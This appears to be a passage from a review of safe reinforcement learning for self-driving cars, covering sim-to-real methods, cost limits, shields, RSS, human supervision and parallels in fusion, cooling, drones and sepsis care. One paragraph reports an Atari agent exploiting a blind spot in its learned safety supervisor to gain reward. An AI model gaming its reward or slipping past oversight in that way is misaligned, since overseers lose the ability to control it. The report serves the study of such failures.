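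Rowe and colleagues tested how much the details of this step matter for their Gigapixel policies. The single-path policy scored 33.2 in HUGSIM with the full method, which freezes the planning part and matches the internal signals for photographs and drawings. When they required only the final plan to match, the score fell to 18.5. When they also let the planning part change, the score fell to 15.8. Retraining everything on real images evidently erased some of what the policy had learned through self-play.

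The method needs a drawing to match each photograph, so someone has to reconstruct the position of every road user from the recording. It also cannot add anything the simulator left out. Gigapixel has no debris, weather or changes in lighting, so the frozen planner never learned to handle them.

### From CARLA to a real van

Sim2Real-AD, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, combines calibration with a change to the policy's input. It trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a single CARLA town, with rewards partly from AI models that interpret images and describe the danger in words. Those models do not run in the van, so the policy is small enough to make 20 decisions a second.

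The policy's input is an overhead map of its surroundings, which CARLA can supply perfectly but a van cannot. Huang and colleagues therefore ran the image from one front camera through a standard program that labels each pixel as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, then projected the labels onto flat ground to make a map 20 metres square. They also made the policy output a desired curvature and speed instead of steering and throttle commands. A separate controller converts the curvature and speed into commands for the particular vehicle. For a new vehicle, engineers measure the camera's position, look up the wheelbase and maximum steering angle, and tune the speed control. This took about 30 minutes for the van.

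The policy first trained for about a million steps with perfect maps and the new outputs, then for another 500,000 steps with maps made from simulated camera images. The table shows how often the policy completed a simulated route without a collision or other failure.

| Overhead map | Outputs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Original | 0.57 |
| Perfect | Curvature and speed | 0.37 |
| From the camera, after the second stage | Curvature and speed | 0.27 |
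| From the camera, with no adaptation | Original | 0.20 |

The success rate fell by more than half. The adapted policy succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts (0.27), only two more than the unadapted one (0.20). The adapted policy's 22 failures consisted of 9 collisions and 13 red-light violations. Errors in the maps help explain these results. The maps labelled 51% of the area as road when the true figure was 31%, and their vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights hardly overlapped with the real positions.

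On 23 December 2025, Huang and colleagues tested the policy, which they had not trained on any real driving, in the van, an electric Ford E-Transit, in Madison. A safety driver was on board, a separate safety layer capped the speed at 15 km/h, and the van followed a prerecorded route. They ran each task 20 times. They also tested a second policy that used the same camera and control system but was trained with a simpler reward.

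| Task | Successes, main policy | Successes, simpler reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Pass an obstacle in the lane | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Respond correctly to a stop sign | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

These rates are much higher than the 27% in simulation because the tasks were much easier. The simulated routes ran through dense traffic with signals, while the van performed one isolated task at a time at low speed. With only 20 trials, 15 successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%. At the stop sign, the safety driver intervened in 4 of the 20 runs with the main policy and in 16 with the other one. Both policies had the same calibration and camera, so this difference probably comes from the reward they trained with.

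The speed cap may also have contributed to the success rate. When Huang and colleagues replayed recorded camera images through the main policy, the average speed it set was 32.4 km/h when the way was clear and 30.0 km/h when a pedestrian was detected ahead. They treat this only as a check that the policy reacts, since a replay cannot show how the van would have behaved over several seconds. But a reduction of 2.4 km/h would not protect a pedestrian, and the test gives no reason to expect the same success rate without the cap.

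The paper also proves a bound on how much performance the policy can lose on the real vehicle. The bound is the sum of three terms, which cover errors in labelling images, errors in following the desired path, and the remaining difference between simulated and real maps. The last term is divided by (1 − γ)², as in the simulation lemma. With the paper's γ of 0.98, this multiplies the difference by 2,500, so the bound is useful mainly for showing what to improve.

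The bound does not cover unfamiliar roads. Huang and colleagues trained the policy in one small town in the CARLA simulator, and when they tested it in four other CARLA towns, it succeeded on between 0 and 10% of routes. The original policy, which had perfect maps, did equally badly, so the camera and the controls did not cause the failures. The researchers suggest training in more towns and adding a few drives in the real vehicle to the second stage.

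## Can learning be made safe enough to do on the real machine?

Errors in the simulator would matter less if a car could finish its training on real roads. Researchers have let a few real machines learn by trial and error, including a small electric car on a private road and a remote-controlled race car steering around tyres. To limit the harm, they can cap the average penalty for unsafe behaviour, block dangerous actions, keep a safe policy to fall back on or have a person take over. They can also have the program learn only from recordings, without exploring. Each method relies on an assumption that may not hold in public traffic, and none yet makes it acceptable for a car to explore among people who have not agreed to it.

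### Limits on average cost

*Constrained reinforcement learning* separates safety from the reward. The program receives a reward for progress and a separate cost for harm, such as 1 for each crash. Training looks for the policy π that

maximises J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost, and d is a limit that the designers choose. An engineer can then set an acceptable crash rate directly, without having to guess how many points a crash should lose.

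*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that Lagrangian methods dominate this field among programs that have no model of their surroundings. These methods put an adjustable price, λ (lambda), on cost. Training maximises

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

and after each batch of driving it updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

Here η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

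Some invented figures show what this permits. Suppose aggressive driving earns 12 points a drive and crashes on 10% of drives, while cautious driving earns 10 points and never crashes. The limit is one crash per 100 drives, so d is 0.01. The penalty per crash starts at 0, η is 10, and each batch is 100 drives. For simplicity, assume the program immediately switches to whichever style scores better under the current penalty.

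Aggressive driving scores better until λ passes 20. Each aggressive batch raises λ by 10 × (0.10 − 0.01), or 0.9, so the program switches to cautious driving after 23 batches and about 230 crashes. Each cautious batch then lowers λ by 0.1, and once λ drops below 20 the program drives aggressively again. In the long run it drives one aggressive batch for every nine cautious ones and crashes ten times per 1,000 drives, exactly the limit the designers set. Setting d to zero would end the alternation, but λ would still rise only after crashes.

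Actual training runs show the same weakness. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measured the share of training that exceeded the safety limit in two simulated tasks with a car-like robot. It compared the standard way of updating the penalty weight with two methods from control engineering, PID and ADRC, which aim to reduce swings in that weight.

| Task | Plain update | PID | ADRC |
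|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% |

Even the best version exceeded the limit for a fifth to a half of training. *TraCeS* (2025), which introduces another Lagrangian method, acknowledges that such methods aim for "*eventual* constraint satisfaction" and do not guarantee zero violations during training. Those violations are acceptable in a simulator, but on a road each one could be a collision.

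A program might do less harm if it could predict a violation. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested this idea in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*. They trained a second network to predict how many steps remain, up to 60, before the car next collides or leaves the road, and gave its prediction to the policy as an extra input. They added the predictor to five constrained methods and trained each on 5,000 scenes recorded by Waymo and 5,000 from nuPlan. All the driving took place in the MetaDrive simulator, with other vehicles that reacted to the learner. The table shows the average cost per scene in 1,000 scenes kept back for testing, where a car incurs a cost of 2 for every step it spends in a collision or off the road.

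| Method | Waymo, without predictor | Waymo, with predictor | nuPlan, without predictor | nuPlan, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 | 1.52 | 3.26 | 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 | 1.22 | 2.49 | 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 | 1.60 | 1.56 | 3.52 |
| P3O | 1.96 | 1.25 | 3.24 | 2.75 |

The predictor lowered the cost in seven of the ten comparisons but more than doubled it in two others, TRPO-PID and OnCRPO on nuPlan. The lowest cost on either dataset was 1.15, while replaying the human drivers' recorded paths gave 0.16 on Waymo's scenes and 0.07 on nuPlan's. The predictor also helped when Keswani and Bhattacharyya added slight random noise to the simulated distance sensor. The cost of CPO rose from about 2 to over 10 without the predictor but stayed below 3 with it. They tested only one simple type of noise, which does not represent fog or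 a dirty lens well. The predictor also has to learn from violations, so the car has to crash before the predictor can help.

### Blocking dangerous actions

A *shield* checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that fail the check. The learner can still explore the remaining actions. Yan and colleagues call this a hard constraint, whereas a cost limit is a soft one. Some shields calculate every position that other road users could reach in the next few seconds and reject any manoeuvre that could take the vehicle into one of those positions. If no manoeuvre passes the check, an emergency controller takes over.

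Shields can work very well in simulation. In *Towards safe reinforcement learning-based traffic control via safety-layer action correction*, Liu and Mihaylova (2026) added one to PPO, the training method that Gigaflow used, and trained a car among simulated human drivers in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. They report zero constraint violations, which a cost limit cannot guarantee, and competitive training performance compared with a version that used only penalties. But SUMO simulates the movement of traffic, not camera images or the grip of tyres, so they could not test whether the shield would work if the cameras missed a pedestrian or the road was wet.

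A shield needs a definition of "unsafe" that a computer can check many times a second. The best-known one for cars is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and describe it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and can make up for the reasonable mistakes of others. It doesn't promise absolute safety, because a car boxed in on a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from driving into it. Its five rules include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and taking care where visibility is poor.

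The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum following distance. In the worst case that RSS considers, the car in front brakes as hard as it can, and the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only gently. The distance needed is

vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where

- v is the speed of the car behind, and u is the speed of the car in front
- t is the response time of the car behind
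- a is the most it might accelerate during that time
- b is the least it will brake afterwards
- B is the most the car in front might brake.

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The car in front brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the car behind covers 10.4 metres before it responds, reaching 21.5 metres per second, and another 57.8 metres while it brakes. The car in front stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres, close to the 40 metres given by the two-second rule.

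When the gap is more than 43 metres, a learning car may try any speed. When the gap becomes too short, RSS lets the car continue for its response time and then makes it brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. The proof that this prevents collisions considers each dangerous period separately. Each period begins with just enough room to stop in the worst case, so the car gets through it without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a computer program to verify the proof for following and braking, and a method that carries the proof over to the code a car would run.

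### The same rule on ice

The proof assumes that the braking figures are right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that there may be an accident if the car in front brakes harder than B. Allowing for braking of any strength would mean treating every car ahead as stationary, which would raise the safe distance in the example to 68 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) similarly says that a car that had to allow for the best brakes in the world would leave extremely long gaps. The choice of B is therefore a trade-off between safety and usefulness, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to make it.

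Ice affects the car's own braking too. With a coefficient of friction of 0.1, a car can speed up or slow down at only about 1 m/s², so the formula gives very different distances depending on which car is on the ice.

| Car behind | Car in front | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | Dry road | 43 m |
| Ice | Ice | 20 m |
| Ice | Dry road | 195 m |

When both cars are on ice, each needs more than about 200 metres to stop, so their stopping distances differ little. The danger comes when the car in front has already reached dry road and the car behind is still on ice. If the second car is following 43 metres behind, the safe distance on a dry road, it brakes from 72 km/h and hits the stationary car at about 63 km/h.

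A car could try to estimate the grip under each vehicle and adjust its following distance. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) identifies the dangerous error as underestimating the grip of the vehicle in front, because the car then expects that vehicle to stop slowly and follows too closely. In the table, a car on ice that made this mistake would leave 20 metres when it needed 195.

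In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found more complications with RSS. Gravity works against the brakes when a car is going downhill, and a car in a bend has less grip left for braking because it is using some to turn. Brakes also weaken when they overheat or get wet in puddles. Any of these conditions can change partway through an emergency stop.

They also found cases that the original formula misses, because it compares only the two cars' stopping positions. If the braking figures in the dry-road example are swapped, so that the car behind brakes at 8 m/s² and the car in front at only 4, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. The car behind actually needs about 2.4 metres, because it closes in on the other car before its better brakes take effect. Koopman and colleagues add a term for such cases.

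If the car always kept a distance that was safe on an icy hill, it would drive too cautiously for anyone to want it. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, such as a flat dry road or an icy slope, each with its own strict limits. Engineers can then prove the car safe within each set. But the car may misidentify which set it is in, so a learning car could still drive onto ice that it had classed as tarmac.

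### A filter that tightens gradually

Braking hard at a fixed boundary makes for a jerky ride and teaches the learner little about how to approach the boundary. A *control barrier function* restricts the car more as it gets closer. Let h be the margin of safety, for example the present gap minus the safe distance. The filter allows an action only if the margin after the next step, h′, satisfies

h′ ≥ (1 − α)h

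where α (alpha) is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.1, a car with 20 metres to spare may lose 2 metres of its margin in one step, but a car with 1 metre to spare may lose only 10 centimetres. The margin can shrink towards zero but never pass it. If the policy proposes an action that breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies it.

This works only if some permitted action always exists and the filter can predict h′. If the road is more slippery than the filter's model assumes, braking will restore less of the margin than predicted, and the car can cross the boundary even though every action passed the check.

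*Assuring Safety under Uncertainty*, a thesis from the California Institute of Technology, deals with this by combining control barrier functions with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach a margin of error to each prediction. When that margin is wide, the filter can keep the system further from danger. The thesis also shows that widely used models of uncertainty can be highly inaccurate about rare events, which matter most here. A filter that relies on such a model could badly underestimate the chance of black ice and leave no extra room for it.

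### Exploring with a safe policy in reserve

Shields like these need someone to specify what is dangerous. SOOPER, an algorithm from ETH Zurich, instead needs a policy that already drives safely, even if slowly or by a longer route. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) train this cautious policy in a simulator or on recorded data, using worst-case assumptions wherever the simulator or data might be wrong. They then let a second policy explore on the real machine and switch to the cautious one before the situation becomes dangerous.

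At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far in this run to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the machine takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total is below the limit d, the machine takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the run has accumulated a cost of 4 so far. If the pessimistic estimate for a proposed turn is 3, the total is 7 and the turn goes ahead. If the turn leads somewhere unfamiliar and the estimate is 8, the total is 12, which exceeds the limit, so the cautious policy takes over. (The real calculation discounts later costs.) The estimate comes from several neural networks that each predict what the machine will do next. Where their predictions differ, SOOPER treats the difference as a sign of limited data and raises the estimate. As data comes in, the predictions differ less often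 and the machine is allowed to try more.

The exploring policy practices mostly inside this learned model. A practice run ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the exploring policy is credited with only the reward that the cautious policy is guaranteed to earn from that point. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the switch to the cautious policy when it can safely do better. It also earns a bonus for visiting places where the networks' predictions differ, which gradually enlarges the set of actions that can be shown to be safe.

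Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of training, not just at the end. They also prove that the average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero as training goes on. Lagrangian methods offer nothing comparable during training. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The random disturbances are independent of each other and follow a bell curve.
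- The machine's response to its controls changes smoothly, with known limits on how fast it changes and how complicated it is.
- The learned model's margins of error contain the truth.
- The cautious policy really is safe on the real machine, whatever state the machine is in.

The second assumption can fail when a car's tyres suddenly lose grip. The fourth is even harder to meet, because a policy that could drive safely from any situation in city traffic would already solve most of the problem. The limit applies to expected cost, as in the aggressive-driving example, so it allows occasional crashes unless the designers set it very low. Wendl and colleagues list stricter limits on particular situations as future work.

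In five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training and performed at least as well as every other method that also did so. Wendl and colleagues then tested it on a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. A clip on the project page contrasts SOOPER with a standard constrained method that did not stay safe.

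This is evidence that a fast machine can improve by trial and error without breaking its safety limit, but the test was small. If one training run in three broke the limit, five in a row would still stay within it about 13% of the time. The tyres were also stationary, a motion-capture system measured the car's position, and a collision would have had minor consequences for the researchers.

### A person who blocks the mistakes

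In the Atari experiments described earlier, Saunders and colleagues had a person watch every frame for the first 4.5 hours and block any action that would cause a catastrophe. They used these decisions to train a second network, the Blocker, which then replaced the person and was never removed. In Pong and Space Invaders, the programs learned to play well without causing any catastrophes.

Road Runner was harder. The researchers counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe, but dying at the right moment let the program replay that level, where it could score more points than on the second. After 16 million frames, it found that it could wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the examples in the Blocker's training data, so the Blocker did not intervene. A learner searching for reward is likely to find such gaps in its supervisor's training.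 The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the data, which cut deaths by a factor of 20, to one per 10,000 frames. Without supervision, the rate was one per 200.

Human time is another limit. Saunders and colleagues estimate the hours of supervision as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. But the program soon learned to avoid the forbidden zone and tried to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A competent car would be safer to supervise than a beginner, but its supervisor would see far fewer examples of what to block.

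In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) at Wayve trained a neural network by trial and error in a real car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy with one camera. The network started with random weights and learned to follow a lane along 250 metres of private road. Its reward was the car's forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward was in effect the distance the car covered without help. The driver then put the car back in the middle of the lane while the onboard computer updated the policy.

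| Policy | Training | Distance between interventions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Random steering | None | 7 m |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 23 m |
| Learned from raw images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 143 m |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | Completed all 250 m |

A real car learned to follow a lane after driving less than 200 metres, although the results are for the best run of each design and the team had tuned the settings in a simulator beforehand. An episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h. At that speed, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about a metre once the brakes are on, which gave the driver a margin that city streets don't allow. The team adjusted the random steering so that the driver could anticipate it. If another driver wanted to use the road, the team stopped and discarded the episode.

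Kendall and colleagues pointed out that the reward would become less useful as the car improved, because a car that needs help every 20,000 kilometres gets far less feedback than one that needs it every 20 metres. The reward also ignored where the car was supposed to go, and could teach it to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain. According to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), Wayve moved on to complex city driving a year later with a policy that imitated expert drivers.

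People still intervene when training real robots. A method called HIL-SERL stores a person's corrections along with the robot's own experience and learns from both. Another, RLIF, penalizes the robot when a person steps in, so the robot can learn even when the correction is clumsy. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that the operator generally still has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the right action, much like a safety driver. Its method gives these jobs to a second program that learns alongside the robot, but keeps a person as a backup.

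### Learning only from recordings

*Offline reinforcement learning* removes exploration. The program must find a better policy from a fixed set of recordings, with a reward for each step, without taking any actions itself. Unlike imitation learning, it can favor the recorded actions that led to the most reward. If one driver chose gaps in traffic well and another braked smoothly, the program can in principle learn to do both.

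Nobody is at risk during training, but the program cannot try actions to check its estimates. Q-learning updates its estimates using the next action with the highest estimated value, and for actions that no driver took, that value is a guess. If a guess is too high, the error will spread to other estimates, and the program will get no new experience to correct it. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the data. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions, and batch-constrained Q-learning chooses only among actions that resemble the recorded ones.

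Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, object that staying close to the data makes the estimates more reliable but does not make the policy safe. The recordings may include dangerous driving, and the policy may still end up in situations that the recordings do not cover. Their method starts from a *behaviour policy* that varies its actions and is assumed never to leave a set of safe situations, though it may otherwise drive badly. The program learns only from what this policy does, either live or in recordings.

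The method also changes the Q-learning target. In place of the highest value among the next actions, it uses

λ ln Σ π_b(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

where the sum runs over all the next actions, π_b(a) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a, and λ is now a setting that controls how closely the program follows that policy. The method adds a tiny probability to every action so that none is exactly zero.

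Suppose the behaviour policy takes a familiar action, worth 1, 99% of the time, and an almost untried action, which the program wrongly values at 5, 1% of the time. Ordinary Q-learning would use 5 as the value of the next situation. With λ at 1, the new formula gives about 1.4, so the mistake has much less effect. But under the method's own rule for turning values into a policy, the finished program would still choose the almost untried action about 36% of the time.

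Lim and colleagues tested the method on two standard exercises: crossing a small grid with holes in it and balancing a pole on a moving cart. It learned good policies from mediocre safe ones, and at similar scores it usually kept the pole closer to upright than other methods did. When actions varied continuously, as steering and braking do, and the program had to work out the safe policy from recordings, it became too cautious and performed poorly. The researchers call their central assumption "primarily conceptual" and accept that the behaviour policy may be hard to keep safe in some settings. In traffic, whether a situation is safe also depends on what other people do next.

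### Hazards that the model leaves out

All these guarantees depend on a description of the world, and none protects against a hazard missing from it. RSS keeps a safe distance from the vehicles on its list, SOOPER limits the costs its designers defined, and a Blocker stops the kinds of mistake a person has shown it. A cost that counts only the car's own collisions, for instance, leaves out a cyclist who rides into a wall to avoid the car.

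The experiments mostly avoided this problem by giving the learner accurate information. Yan and colleagues use a safe-distance rule to decide which of up to 11 small networks controls the car. In their CARLA tests, the program reads the exact positions of other vehicles from the simulator, and the car's only sensor detects collisions. Their results show that the rule works when those positions are known exactly.

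On a road, the shield usually depends on the same cameras and software as the policy it supervises, so one error can make both fail. In Tempe, Uber's software did not identify the woman as being in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 26 metres away. A shield that relied on that software would not have braked for her any earlier. At the car's speed, stopping with a deceleration of 4 m/s² takes about 38 metres, even if braking starts immediately.

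Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect every object. If each missed one pedestrian in 10,000 and the misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. But darkness, heavy rain or an unusual object can affect both systems at once, which makes shared misses much more frequent. Random exploration adds to the danger because it takes the car into unfamiliar situations, where its sensors and models have been tested least.

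## How have other safety-critical systems handled trial and error?

Engineers in other fields have also had to keep a learner's early mistakes from doing serious damage. Controllers for a fusion device and a racing drone learned in simulators and then worked on the real machines, because good equations describe most of what those machines do. Google's cooling system learned from running data centres, within limits that their operators set. A program that recommends treatment for sepsis learned from patient records, which are a poor test of its advice. The physics of driving is well understood, like that of drone racing, but much of the danger comes from other people's behaviour, which no equations describe reliably.

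### Fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. Its controller must keep adjusting the voltages on the surrounding coils, or the plasma drifts into the wall and the experiment ends. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to do this. The team came from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, which runs TCV, the research tokamak they used.

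All the exploration took place in a simulator that solves the equations for the balance between magnetic force and plasma pressure. The team ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, and training usually took one to three days. The network earned reward for matching a target current, position and shape. If it broke an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current, the run ended with a large penalty. The team also used rewards and early endings to keep the network out of conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate, so it had little chance to exploit those errors. They also randomised properties such as the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance.

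On the real machine, a conventional controller started each experiment and then handed all 19 coils over to the network, after 0.087 seconds in the basic test. The network set their voltages 10,000 times a second. During training it had picked voltages at random around an average, but on TCV it used only the average, so it did no exploring. Without retuning, it kept the plasma's boundary within about 0.75 centimetres of the target, and the team considered 2 centimetres a reasonable goal. It also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds.

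The method still had significant drawbacks compared with conventional control, according to *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), a follow-up by DeepMind and the TCV team. The new version improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation and cut training time to a third or less.

Since then, researchers have tried learned controllers on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues trained each controller in under 24 hours and switched it on near the end of other teams' experiments, so that a failure would not spoil those teams' work (*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, 2025). In an early test, the plasma pressure was higher than in the reference case and the controller drove too little current through the coils, so the plasma swelled towards the wall. The researchers then trained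 new controllers using temperature and density profiles measured on the machine. With one of these, the average shape error was below 1.2 centimetres in most experiments.

In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) prepared their controller for broken sensors by switching off a random 30% of the magnetic sensors in each training run. The table gives average errors, in centimetres, when the controller had to hold the plasma in a fixed shape. The X-point is where the plasma's boundary crosses itself.

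| Controller | Where it ran | Shape error | X-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Training simulator | 4.02 | 1.03 |
| Learned | Second simulator | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Learned | DIII-D | 3.41 | 6.91 |
| Conventional | Second simulator | 1.87 | 1.04 |

The learned controller matched the overall plasma shape slightly better on the real machine than in either simulator, but its X-point error was much larger. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's raw sensor readings may have a constant offset that the conventional software corrects but that was absent from the learned controller's training. The plasma stayed in a safe configuration throughout. The conventional controller was clearly more accurate in simulation, so the main argument for the learned one is that it can work with missing sensors.

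DIII-D also has a software framework called PACMAN between its learned controllers and the hardware, which Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*. PACMAN caps every command at fixed limits, much as a shield would. If an essential sensor fails, or two controllers give conflicting orders, it sends no command. Rothstein and colleagues admit that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest adding an automatic shutdown sequence. They report five experiments, including one in which a reinforcement learning controller set the heating power. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reported that the work was published in a fusion journal that September. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) have applied learned models to shutting down the plasma at TCV, in *Learning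 plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*.

### Data-centre cooling

Google's system for cooling data centres learned on real equipment. From 2016, it recommended settings for the cooling plant, and operators applied them by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that by 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system then picks the combination that should use the least energy without breaking its safety limits.

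Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms for Google's data centre program. The program discards any action to which it assigns low confidence. It checks the rest against limits written by the operators, and the data centre's own control system checks them again. If the program breaks a limit, control switches automatically to a neutral state, and operators can return to the old rules at any time. Google also kept the program within a narrower range of settings than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

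When direct control began, the plant used about 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before. Nine months later it used around 30% less, and the number of training examples had grown from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. These are Google's own figures, and they compare the plant with its past performance, so other changes at the data centres may account for part of the gain.

In a related Google experiment, a reinforcement learning program learned much faster. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) reports that the program started from scratch and learned to regulate temperature and airflow safely on a real server floor in a few hours. Learning on the real equipment is far easier to justify here than in a car, because a cooling plant that needs a decision every five minutes gives people time to notice a mistake. A car that makes ten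 decisions a second would make 3,000 in those five minutes.

### Drone racing

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flies through a series of gates using only its own sensors and computer. It learned with PPO in a simulator, where it earned points for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. If it hit a gate or left the course, it lost 5 points and the attempt ended. Training took 100 million steps, or 50 minutes on one workstation.

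The researchers then used a small amount of real flying to correct the simulator:

1. They flew the drone around the real course three times, for about 50 seconds in total. Motion-capture cameras supplied its exact position, so it did not yet depend on its own error-prone estimate.
2. They compared the recordings with the simulator. The drone's errors in estimating its own position varied randomly, so they fitted a statistical model that generates similar random errors. The errors in the simulated physics were mostly repeatable, so they corrected each simulated moment using the five most similar recorded ones.
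3. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy there for another 20 million steps.

The Swift drone therefore made its beginner's mistakes in simulation, and its policy could already fly when it collected real data. In simulated tests with realistic errors, three rival methods without real data could not complete a single lap, including one trained with randomised physics. Real data improved the rivals, but only Swift finished the course reliably.

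Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, and its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. Swift's policy received no information about the other drone, so it could not steer clear of its opponent or take fewer risks when ahead. Swift also relied on the course looking the same to its cameras as in training, and a change in lighting could make it fail. The pilots sat away from the course wearing headsets, so collisions damaged drones but did not injure people.

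### Sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a program that recommends doses of both.

The AI Clinician is a program that recommends doses for treating sepsis. Its developers could not let it experiment on patients and had no good enough simulator of the human body, so they used offline reinforcement learning on records of 17,083 intensive care admissions. For every four-hour period, the program chose among 25 combinations of doses, with a reward if the patient survived for 90 days and a penalty if the patient died. On a scale from −100 to +100, it scored an estimated 84.5 on records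 from 128 other hospitals, while the doctors' decisions scored 56.9. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the program's advice. The researchers did not use the program to treat anyone, and they called for clinical trials.

The estimate is the weak point. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain why records can mislead, using sepsis as their example. Three of the AI Clinician's creators were among the authors. A common way to estimate how a new policy would have done is to give each patient's outcome a weight:

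weight = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × (p₃/q₃) × …

Each fraction stands for one treatment decision, where p is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received and q is the probability that the doctors would. If the policy always picks the same treatment in a given situation, p is either 1 or 0, and one mismatch removes the patient from the estimate.

Suppose doctors choose the policy's treatment half the time. The average patient in Gottesman and colleagues' data had 13 decisions, and the chance that all 13 match the policy's is 1 in 8,192. Only about two of the 19,275 patients would count, each with a weight of 8,192, so the result would depend entirely on whether those two lived or died. More refined methods reduce this problem, but in the researchers' tests they still could not reliably separate good policies from bad ones.

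The learned advice could also be wrong. Gottesman and colleagues found that policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors usually treat these patients aggressively, but they often die anyway, and the records contain almost no cases where doctors withheld aggressive treatment, so the program rated the untried option more highly. The results also depended on how the researchers grouped similar patients. When they repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the new policies matched the original one on only 26% of treatments.

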